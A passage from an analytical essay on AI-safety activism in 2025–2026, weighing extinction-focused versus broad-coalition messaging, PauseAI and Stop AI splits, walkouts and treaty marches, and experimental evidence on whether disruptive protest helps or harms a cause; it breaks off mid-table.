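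People may disbelieve an extreme message, as the conservatives in the July focus groups did. But disbelief cannot be the only problem, because few of the American voters who already expect extinction treat AI as a leading issue. Convincing more people to expect extinction might therefore not move them to act.

A message about a nearer harm is easier to believe and seems to have more appeal, but it may win support for measures that don't address the distant danger. A parent who joins a campaign because of what a chatbot told a teenager could be satisfied with an age limit, which would do nothing to keep a more capable system under control. Trippenbach and colleagues, who recommend starting with such harms, admit that a campaign could stall at parental controls and content warnings. It could also be subject to movement capture.

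They propose choosing remedies that work for both. A law that requires companies to test a chatbot before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers could begin as a response to a child's death and later apply to catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting environmental agenda. The comparison shows that this can happen, but environmentalists had decades, and many AI campaigners think they have only a few years.

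Engagious recommends putting everything into one story. A speaker would begin with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then describe the break-in at Hugging Face, move on to possible catastrophes, and finish with specific rules. There is some support for combining these topics, since Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not reliably make people less worried about immediate harms. The order is also sensible, because listeners hear about the least familiar danger only after a real example of it. However, Engagious did not compare this order with any other, so it may be no better than starting with the break-in.

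Participants in the focus groups supported all six of the policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents, and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as a general idea but accepted the specific measures. Campaigners for such rules may not need to persuade anyone that humanity could die out.

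### The case for saying it plainly

Some campaigners refuse to soften their message. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the title as an example of a message that people notice and then dismiss.

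The title is cleverer than that criticism suggests. It states a threat that includes the reader and implies a remedy that would certainly work, which is for nobody to build it. In Witte's model, its weakness is that readers may doubt the whole world could be persuaded to stop.

Its defenders argue that if the only adequate remedy is drastic, campaigners will eventually have to tell people about the danger that justifies it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. The six policies in the Engagious groups are much weaker. Someone who worries about jobs might support a halt for a while, but would have no reason to insist on one after being guaranteed work.

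Another argument is that campaigners who expect extinction but talk only about chatbots and jobs risk losing trust. They are hiding their main reason for campaigning, and supporters may feel used once a journalist or an opponent points this out. Soares's 2025 essay, *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger*, also argues that listeners notice when speakers are embarrassed by their concerns and take those concerns less seriously. None of the message tests varied how confidently a speaker talked, so they neither support nor refute this claim. They also compared short messages, while Yudkowsky and Soares make their case at length.

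A survey at Harvard in March 2026 offers some evidence on the longer version. Soares spoke about the book for about 13 minutes, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 audience members' estimates, before and after the event, of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

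The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their estimate, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The biggest shift was among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Kestin put several counterarguments to Soares, for example that AI systems trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier designs would have. Soares replied to them immediately, whereas readers in the AI Impacts polls saw counterarguments without replies. His replies may be why hearing the other side did not turn this audience against the warning.

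Kestin and Soares acknowledge the limits of their survey. People who go to an evening talk about a book with that title are unusual, and 93 percent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They answered again straight after the event, when some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares also co-wrote the book and gave the talk. The survey is fair evidence that a blunt argument does not repel interested newcomers, but it provides no evidence about people who would never have come.

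A shorter text may also have some effect. In a small pilot by the AI safety organiser Wilson, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures probably overstate the change, because asking people whether an article has changed their minds encourages them to say yes. AI Impacts instead asked for estimates before and after, and found hardly any change.

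The evidence on fear does not settle this dispute. Stronger fear brought no added benefit in the health studies, which suggests that campaigners gain little by choosing the most frightening words. The lack of any general backfire suggests that they also lose little by using those words if they believe them, although the climate experiment is a reason to avoid gloom when the goal is sustained effort. The best description therefore depends largely on what a campaign wants. A campaign for testing and incident reports can probably get support by talking about harms that people already recognise, while one for a worldwide halt has to explain why such a drastic step is necessary and persuade people that it could work.

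## Can a broad coalition keep its attention on the long-term risk?

A campaign that recruits people through their worries about jobs, children or electricity bills may end up working mainly on those issues. In 2026 a volunteer who helped found PauseAI's Australian branch estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. This is one person's impression of a small group. But the share is probably higher in a broader coalition, because PauseAI asks for a halt to the most advanced AI, which should attract people with long-term worries more than most campaigns do.

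The Australian volunteers focus their message to politicians and journalists on extinction. When someone raises data centers, they try to stick to the facts and steer the conversation back to extinction. That seems workable for a few people writing to members of parliament, but AI campaigners disagree about whether a mass movement could do the same.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a broad coalition could not keep its attention on the long-term risk. Writing in 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, he observes that arguments about losing control of AI have had plenty of publicity without becoming a popular cause. He concludes that a large movement would have to draw on feelings people already have about work, the environment, inequality and technology companies, and he expects this to go wrong in five ways.

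First, movements need fixed demands, but useful AI policies keep changing. People join because of a general idea and a specific demand, and they judge success by the demand, so leaders who change it look like traitors. Leicht thinks a demand to halt AI at the level of GPT-4, or to impose special rules on any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, would have been unworkable by 2025, partly because companies had begun to get more of their improvements from computing done after training. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union succeeded with a single demand, but its supporters had many different reasons for wanting it, and afterwards nobody could lead them on to another cause. The smaller measures that AI safety advocates had agreed on, such as protection for whistleblowers, seemed to Leicht too modest to attract a mass movement.

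Second, nobody can see progress. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show their supporters why. Campaigners against extinction risk have no such count. Some apparent victories could also be harmful. If companies stopped releasing their most capable models but kept using them internally, the public would see fewer alarming products while the danger might be growing.

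Third, leaders who can't explain what to do next will lose control to allies who can. Limits on data centers or protections for workers are easier to explain than AI safety policy, and they win more votes. Leicht expects the result to be an "everything bagel of populist commitments". The coalition would also be weak in negotiations, because a legislator who hears only that people want AI regulation can pass whichever measure is easiest and claim the credit.

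Fourth, organised support looks manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht attributes this partly to populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose opposition looked genuine. A politician who hears from 5,000 opponents of AI cares less about their votes than about how many other people agree with them. The 5,000 are much weaker evidence of wider agreement if a donor paid to recruit them.

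Fifth, the public will blame experts for what activists do. Few people know the field well enough to tell a researcher from a protester, and the two may share donors. Leicht accepts research suggesting that radical groups can benefit moderate ones, but only when people see the two as clearly distinct, and he doubts they would here.

A campaign can usually reduce the first of these dangers only by accepting more of the third, and vice versa. A movement that refuses to change its demand is hard for allies to take over but may become outdated, while the flexibility that lets a movement follow the technology also lets allies change its demand. Leicht fears both dangers, and a single movement could still suffer from both, for instance by clinging to an old slogan while its staff worked on something else.

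The argument about manufactured support seems overstated. Almost every successful movement had organisers, including the nuclear freeze, and the millions who voted for the freeze were still real voters. Politicians have good reason to discount paid callers, but less reason to discount people who joined a campaign because they agreed with it.

### What the replies answer

PauseAI published its own case for a movement in 2026. It had an interest in the conclusion, since it was asking for donations and expected to run out of money in October. It said it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and had a presence in more than 15 countries.

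PauseAI's answer to the problem of changing policies is a division of labour borrowed from the American activist Bill Moyer. In Moyer's scheme, a movement needs ordinary citizens who treat the concern as normal, organisers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue onto the agenda. PauseAI sees itself as the organiser. It asks only for a pause secured by an international treaty, and leaves the drafting to specialists at groups such as ControlAI.

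This is a good reply, because the case for a pause does not depend on how companies divide their computing between training and use. It should therefore go out of date more slowly than a numerical threshold, although specialists would still have to define what counts as an advanced system. A worldwide pause also gives AI safety a goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, which Leicht said it lacked. PauseAI is less convincing when it says it would support a better measure if one emerged. An organisation with "pause" in its name would find that difficult, for the reasons Leicht gives.

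PauseAI also disputes Leicht's view that a lack of political support is unlikely to be what holds safety policy back. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, a member of the European Parliament said she agreed with the group but needed more public support. Her remark is consistent with opinion polls, in which AI ranks low among people's concerns. It is also a polite way to decline a request, so it does not show that she would have acted if more voters had written to her.

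To prevent capture, PauseAI requires its national groups to adopt the same values, public positions and code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. Members may also recognise bad ideas themselves. When a volunteer suggested ethical investment guidelines that considered companies' contributions to catastrophic risk, a representative with experience in climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use such a scheme as they had used greenwashing.

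These rules can stop a branch from changing the message, but they cannot control how powerful outsiders use the pressure a movement creates. One critic pointed to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from railway companies and which the railways arguably came to use against competition. AI companies might likewise accept a ban on dangerous research, obtain an exception for approved "safety" work, and continue much the same research while their rivals had to stop. Leicht worries mostly about allies with other grievances, but capture by the industry could be worse, because many supporters would mistake it for a victory and stop campaigning.

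There is also some evidence that PauseAI itself does not always keep its message on the long-term risk. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a march in London that PauseAI organised with other groups. A sympathetic marcher later complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. PauseAI reported that, at a citizens' assembly after the march, people who had come because of present harms agreed on a pause. But the same marcher remembered tables of about eight people listing their concerns, and said the organisers had settled on the pause beforehand.

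That disagreement is small but important, because the case for a broad coalition assumes that some people who join over one concern will come to worry about another. An organiser could test this by asking marchers what concerns them most before an event and again some months later, but none appears to have done so.

Campaigners interviewed by Transformer respond differently to the fear of capture. Alex McCoy, who works with left-wing allies at the advocacy group Humans First, expects Congress to legislate on AI whatever safety advocates do, and expects the groups that organise to shape the result. If he is right, advocates who stay out of coalitions will have no influence on the law and will not keep their cause pure. Existential risk came last in the Seismic Foundation's message test, so it has little prominence to lose if advocates combine it with more popular causes.

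This is probably the best reply to Leicht, because it changes what a captured movement has to be compared with. It shows only that extinction might otherwise be on no one's agenda, not that it would stay on a coalition's. Leicht conceded to Transformer that there is a wide gap between the field's insiders and everyone else, and said he had no solution.

McCoy also argues that job losses, surveillance and data centers all stem from a small group of investors and executives having too much power and nobody to restrain them. This is an attractive message for a coalition, but many extinction campaigners fear a different danger. A superintelligent system that researchers do not know how to control could be just as deadly if a democratic government built it. Higher taxes on AI companies, or public ownership of them, might solve the problem McCoy describes without making such a system any easier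 to control. As with the quarrels over the causes of the arms race, allies who agree on whom to oppose may later discover that they want different things.

Other activists challenge Leicht's preference for quiet work by experts. They point to a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and submit to audits. Experts had favoured this sort of moderate measure, but leading AI companies opposed the bill and the governor vetoed it. These activists reason that if companies fight even modest rules, advocates lose little by asking for more. The veto shows that a moderate proposal can still fail, but one case is weak evidence that moderation cannot work.

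None of these replies fully answers the charge that organised support looks manufactured. John Sherman's plan to send out ordinary people as messengers might even strengthen that charge if their neighbours learned that a national group had recruited them.

Leicht's worry about blame falling on experts also has some support. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced of a podcast in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want AI shut down. The episode shows how easily one speaker can embarrass a research organisation, though the Center was able to distance itself quickly. Doing so is harder for groups with similar names. PauseAI and PauseAI US have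 separate leaders, but people in the field doubt that outsiders can tell them apart.

### A walkout with 22 partners

The National Walkout to Freeze AI, on 20 October 2026, brought together many of the causes that Leicht expected to take over a safety movement. It was organised by Irreplaceable, a non-profit that had launched only that August. According to KQED, the group's founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, who wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and bring about federal legislation.

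People who feared extinction joined this coalition after others had started it, much as McCoy recommends, so "capture" is not quite the right word for what happened.

Irreplaceable began with 18 partner organisations and had 22 a few days before the walkout. The 22 included four climate or environmental groups (the Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, Food & Water Watch and the Campus Climate Network), youth groups such as Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow, the women's groups UltraViolet and the Women's March, and a labour union, National Nurses United. Judging by their names and work, only about three exist mainly to campaign about AI, among them Stop the AI Race, a group that fears superintelligence. If each partner had one vote on whether to accept a compromise from Congress, the others could outvote these groups by about 19 to 3.

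Even so, extinction was prominent in the coalition's national message. Irreplaceable's page for the walkout carried seven quotations from AI company staff and senators. An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and an OpenAI researcher wrote that AI might kill everyone. Others spoke of losing control or called for a slowdown. None of the seven mentioned jobs, the climate or surveillance.

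The organisers' own text, which followed, also began with the warning from AI's builders that it "could kill us all". It then moved on to stolen work, lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance. Extinction was less prominent in the walkout's slogan, which was a refusal to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profit.

Extinction seems to have been less prominent at the events themselves. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) listed the subjects that speakers at the Massachusetts State House would cover: jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety. Public safety could include extinction, but few readers would infer that from the list. Outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, KQED saw signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". An organiser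 from Stop the AI Race also spoke there, so the crowd may well have heard about the risk of extinction. A preview and a few signs are an incomplete record of what people said.

In the coalition's material, company employees' warnings serve partly as evidence against their employers. If a company's own researchers think its product might kill everyone, people have another reason not to trust it with their jobs or their water. Using the warnings this way helps hold the coalition together, because a nurse or a climate activist can accept the argument without working out how likely extinction is. But it doesn't commit them to anything, since they could drop the warnings and still have all their original reasons for opposing the companies.

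The demand to "Freeze AI" was simple, but it did not specify which systems should stop, for how long or what would allow work to resume. KQED described a pause that would give Congress and the public time to set guardrails, while the Boston organisers wanted a freeze and more public participation in decisions. A legislator could hold public hearings, introduce a modest bill and claim to have met most of these demands. A more specific demand was available in the legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

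The walkout was widespread but sparsely attended. Activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED, but only about two dozen came to OpenAI's office. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one campus, SUNY Purchase. If the average site drew between 24 and 60 people, the national total was between 1,200 and 3,000. A few large rallies could make that estimate much too low. Still, the walkout, held on a weekday two months after the coalition was founded, evidently drew at most a small fraction of its partners' members.

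### Marches with one demand

Stop the AI Race, one of the walkout's partners, organises its own marches with a much narrower message. Michaël Trazzi, one of the 2025 hunger strikers, founded the group. For its march in March 2026, the group announced "one demand": that the head of every leading AI company publicly commit to pausing development of the most advanced models if every other company does the same.

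The novelist Robin Sloan joined the next San Francisco march, in July, because of that demand. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) praises the demand as one the companies could conceivably meet, and adds that a march against AI in general would not have been worth joining. Sloan was not sure that the danger was as grave as the most worried marchers believed, but thought the world would benefit from a pause anyway. One marcher is weak evidence, but a single demand is supposed to work this way, by letting people with different estimates of the risk march together without first settling their disagreement.

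The four protests in the same city allow a rough comparison:

| San Francisco protest in 2026 | Demand | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 21 March | Each company head promises to pause if all the others do | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| Saturday, 11 July | The same promise | Low hundreds |
| Tuesday, 20 October | A freeze on AI development | About two dozen |
| Saturday, 14 November | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence | About 150 |

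Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, also put the July crowd in the hundreds. On these figures, the single-demand marches drew several times as many people as the walkout. But the marches were on Saturdays, while the walkout was on a Tuesday and concentrated on campuses elsewhere. San Francisco also has unusually many people who work on AI or know someone who does. The table shows that a narrow message can match a broad one in such a city, but not which would do better in a place like Ohio.

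The marches also bear on Leicht's claim that movements can't change their demands. In September 2025, Trazzi's group asked Google DeepMind for a conditional pause. By March 2026 it was asking the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and by November it was asking the American and Chinese governments for a treaty. The group changed its demand twice in 14 months without any obvious split. It could do so because it kept the principle that everyone should stop together. Switching from a pause to, say, compulsory audits would be a harder test, and a few hundred committed marchers are easier to redirect than a few million.

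The group could also point to progress. In January 2026, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would be open to a conditional pause, which had been the main demand of the September protest. By July, the Anthropic Institute had written that it expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. These statements are the kind of visible milestone that Leicht thought AI safety lacked. It is unclear whether the protests caused them, and no company had paused. A company gives up little by making a conditional promise while it can expect its rivals to keep going, so a campaign could win this demand from every chief executive without slowing the race.

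That may be why the November marches turned to governments. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) quotes a former software engineer in the San Francisco crowd, who said that if Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if the United States alone did, China would. The marchers wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet at a summit in Shenzhen, to negotiate a treaty against building AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. Extinction was the central theme. Trazzi told the crowd that companies might soon build AI intelligent enough to kill everyone there.

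Organisers planned marches in New York, Washington and Paris for the same day. The Paris route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese one and ended at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's announcement, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, called for an agreement to stop the AI arms race. Such an agreement would not necessarily ban superintelligence, since two governments could stop racing and still build it slowly. The announcement appeared under ecology and surveillance, causes that French activists already knew.

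Five days later, Trump told the summit that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). A few small marches could hardly have changed that. But his answer to the marchers' single demand was clear. Asking for one thing is a mixed blessing because supporters can tell when they have lost as well as when they have won.

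The *March to Stop Superintelligence*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies campaign, asks people to pledge to march for an international treaty. It tries to avoid a discouraging turnout by waiting until 100,000 people have pledged. The organisers then aim to give at least a month's notice, or less if an emergency pushed pledges past that number. This suits people with high thresholds in Granovetter's sense, who will come only if many others do. But the march may never happen. Sometime in 2026, a supporter found that only a little over 1,000 people had pledged, about 1 percent of the target.

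### One demand, a list or separate groups?

A list of demands lets each partner in a coalition ask for what its members want and gives legislators several ways to help, but it also lets legislators choose the demands that are easiest to grant. Suppose a coalition has 1,000 active members, of whom 400 care most about jobs, 350 about data centers and 250 about a treaty on superintelligence. Congress then pays for retraining and restricts data centers. If people stop campaigning once they get what they wanted, the coalition loses three-quarters of its active members, and the 250 who want a treaty have gained nothing.

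A single demand prevents legislators from declaring victory on the movement's behalf, but it cannot make members care about a danger that was not their reason for joining. If the same 1,000 people had demanded only a freeze, Congress could not claim to have granted it by paying for retraining, and the coalition's leaders could truthfully tell members that they had not won. But a member who was mainly worried about her job might still leave, as many supporters of the test ban did once the fallout had gone.

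The demand also has to be specific. "Freeze AI Now" and the conditional pause are both single demands, but only the conditional pause makes clear who must do what, and when. "Freeze AI Now" is easier to chant and can hold a wider coalition. For people whose main concern is extinction, a wider coalition is worth having only if they can agree with their partners in advance on what would count as a freeze. Before anyone in Congress offers a concession, it would also help to agree on which ones would not count.

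Leicht prefers separate groups for separate constituencies. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against sexual abuse images of children. Unions could similarly campaign about work, and artists about copyright. Each group would speak for people with a direct interest, so it would be hard to capture and its mistakes would not damage the reputation of safety researchers. Leicht hopes such groups would still add political strength to safety policy when their interests overlapped with it.

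A campaign in New York shows the appeal and limits of this approach. AIM for NYC's *Rally at the PEP* called on parents and others to demand that the mayor and the schools chancellor cancel AI pilot projects in high schools. Those two officials could grant the demand, and it would be clear whether they had. Yet even this narrow campaign also raised complaints about billionaires and polluting data centers, so separate groups do not necessarily keep their grievances separate. And if the city cancelled the pilots, the campaigners would have no particular reason to move on to superintelligence.

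Separate groups could also bring back the problem of manufactured support in a worse form. Donors who fear extinction might pay for an artists' group because it would slow AI companies down. If a journalist found out, the artists would look like a front for somebody else's cause, even if they sincerely objected to how companies used their work. A group that openly campaigns for a treaty, by contrast, has no hidden purpose to expose. Leicht's plan works best where the constituency would have organised without the donors, but the donors have less to contribute in those cases.

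A group focused on extinction risk can combine these choices by keeping one specific demand of its own and joining unions or parents' groups on bills that serve both causes, such as compulsory testing and incident reports. Stop the AI Race did roughly this in the autumn of 2026, when it lent its name and a speaker to the October walkout and held its own treaty marches 25 days later. It gave up little because it was a minor partner in someone else's event. The arrangement would be harder to maintain if the coalition endorsed a popular jobs bill that put no limit on advanced AI, because the smaller group would have to decide whether to oppose its allies in public.

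In Pittsburgh, some activists are trying to start with a treaty on superintelligence and recruit other groups to support it. Their coalition, founded in 2026, wants the United States and China to agree to the treaty. Its members include a university effective altruism club, a student Democratic group and two unions with about 1,000 members each. The unions have plenty of reasons to worry about AI that the treaty would not address.

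## Does confrontational protest help or harm the cause?

Campaigners who agree on a demand can still disagree about how to press for it. An inside strategy depends on the trust of officials and companies, which a campaign can lose by seeking the public attention that an outside strategy needs. For example, an action that gets a campaign onto the evening news may also lead a minister to refuse a meeting.

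The inside strategy has had some success on AI. Transformer lists President Biden's 2023 executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the rules on testing and transparency in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump cancelled the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Advocates of an outside strategy hope politicians will find it harder to undo a measure that has many organised supporters.

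An outside strategy can stay within the law, through marches, petitions or hunger strikes. It can also include civil disobedience, which is nonviolent but deliberate lawbreaking, such as blocking the entrance to an office. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI all condemn violence and threats of violence. People often call both civil disobedience and violence "radical", and some of the best-known experiments combine the two, which makes their results harder to apply.

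### Two splits in a small movement

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who founded Stop AI in 2024, had been involved in PauseAI. They wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

Stop AI then protested repeatedly at OpenAI. In December 2025 Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from the company's premises. The group got its widest coverage a month earlier, when someone from its legal defence team served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Michaël Trazzi, who stayed within the law, similarly told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that protesters have to come every day and be "actually annoying".

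In the second split, PauseAI's chief executive told supporters in 2026 that the organisation no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. The reason was Elmore's public criticism of individuals, not lawbreaking. PauseAI said it would point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character because it thought they would drive away people it needed to persuade. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* makes the related argument that politicians are starting to act because the group is peaceful and lawful.

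Elmore had already defended these "callouts" on her blog, writing that keeping quiet to spare AI developers' feelings would "sell out the entire world for their comfort". She thinks polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that callouts bring in donations and recruits. Shapira says in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that Elmore has targeted not only company employees but also Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop superintelligence as much as she does.

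PauseAI also said that attacking someone's character violated its commitment to nonviolence. Several people in AI safety objected, and they had a point. A harsh post about an engineer may be unfair or unwise, but it is not violence. A movement that needs the public to understand the difference should not treat the two as the same. PauseAI's practical argument is stronger. One British supporter recalled hesitating to join because Elmore's approach seemed to have PauseAI's approval. Neither side appears to have measured whether callouts gain more supporters than they lose.

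### The threat in 2025 and the attack in 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to kill people at the company's offices. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. In April 2026 Kirchner was still missing, and Stop AI said it had removed both its founders the previous year.

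On 10 April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had allegedly also gone to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Reporters soon found that the suspect had used the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. It said the suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack, and admitted that a moderator had begun deleting his messages before colleagues realised investigators might need them.

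Stop AI said the suspect had introduced himself on its forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When the answer was a firm yes, he stopped posting. The group condemned the attack and said its leaders were committed to nonviolence. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that nonviolent organising was more important after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

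PauseAI also argued that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Both claims could be true, since a warning could frighten someone and an organised group could then calm them down. One attack cannot show which effect is larger. If the suspect is guilty, the forums' rules did not stop him. No evidence has emerged that either group encouraged him.

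Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. Whether a confrontational group helps or harms a moderate one may depend on whether the public makes this distinction. Lubrano also thought that ignoring the campaigners' concerns could feed resentment.

### The activist's dilemma

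Protesters who block a road usually get more coverage than protesters who hold placards beside it, but they also annoy more people. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how much this matters, with 3,399 participants in total. Participants learned about protests for causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump. Some protests were moderate. Others, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, were "extreme", meaning that people saw them as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both.

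In all six experiments, people supported a movement less if its protesters used extreme actions, and in five they also supported its central cause less. The researchers think support fell because people considered the actions immoral, felt less emotionally connected to the protesters, and so identified less with the movement. Activists may not expect this. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the research, found that self-identified activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought such tactics would win over the public.

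James Ozden, the founder of Social Change Lab, has objected that these experiments (*Feinberg et al., 2020*) showed every participant a protest, whereas in real life far more people hear about the disruptive ones. For example, a march that reached 100,000 people and won over 2 percent of them would gain 2,000 supporters. A blockade that reached 5 million people would gain 5,000, even if it won over only 0.1 percent.

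This reply works only if the blockade wins over more people than it puts off. If it lost the support of 0.1 percent, the extra coverage would turn a small loss into a loss of 5,000 supporters. Experiments that compare extreme protests with moderate ones cannot settle this, because they do not show whether an extreme protest is worse than no protest.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a French experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, while a control group read about no protest. Compared with the control group, people who read about the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel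 companies. These drops were larger for more extreme actions.

Other researchers have found that confrontational protest reduces support for the activists but not for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint reduced support for the protesters but apparently not for the climate movement or climate action. In *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens found that people disliked mass obstruction by climate activists but did not support the activists' goals significantly less. The French result deserves more weight than the two smaller studies because samples of a few hundred people can easily miss a modest effect.

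These experiments measured opinion soon after people read a short description. They leave out much of what confrontational protesters hope to achieve, such as putting direct pressure on a company or getting a neglected subject into the news.

### What Just Stop Oil got for its publicity

The British group Just Stop Oil, which demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, is an example of this trade-off. Between 2022 and 2025 its members blocked roads, interrupted sports events and threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that the group got much more press coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a march in London at least a hundred times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just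 Stop Oil's small disruptions that month got more attention.

The group could not control what its coverage was about. A news database most often classified the articles under civil unrest, followed by crime and legal action, and filed almost as many under tennis as under climate change. The *Daily Mail* used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of the articles that mentioned the group. Still, some of the coverage reached new readers. In July 2023, after protesters had disrupted Wimbledon and a cricket match, 427 sports articles mentioned climate change, compared with an average of 157.

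Berglund and colleagues argue that "counterproductive" can mean four things: turning the public against the demand, turning it against the movement, making policy on the issue worse, or provoking a crackdown on protest. They found no sign that Just Stop Oil had turned the public or policymakers against Britain's plan to cut net carbon emissions to zero. The group did make new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue. It was less clear whether it had reduced support for the climate movement or provoked a crackdown. In July 2024, a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison.

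An earlier campaign, by Just Stop Oil in April 2022, does not seem to have damaged the cause either. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* reports that public support for climate policies did not fall afterwards. The most natural explanation is that people already had opinions about climate change that a few protests did not change.

### When a radical group helps a moderate one

A group that loses support may still benefit its more moderate allies. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that donations to moderate organisations rose when radical action peaked, perhaps because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). But historical evidence alone cannot show that the radicals caused the increase. Activists might also turn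 to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already attracting all the support.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate one. In two experiments with 2,772 participants in total, each person read about two fictitious groups, one after the other. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate. The researchers varied whether the first group had a moderate or radical agenda, and whether it used moderate or radical tactics.

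The first experiment concerned animal rights. In the radical version, activists blocked traffic, threw animal blood on meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment concerned climate change, and activists in its radical version damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. In the moderate versions of both experiments, activists held marches and teach-ins.

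| Average rating | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal rights (seven-point scale)** | | |
| Support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
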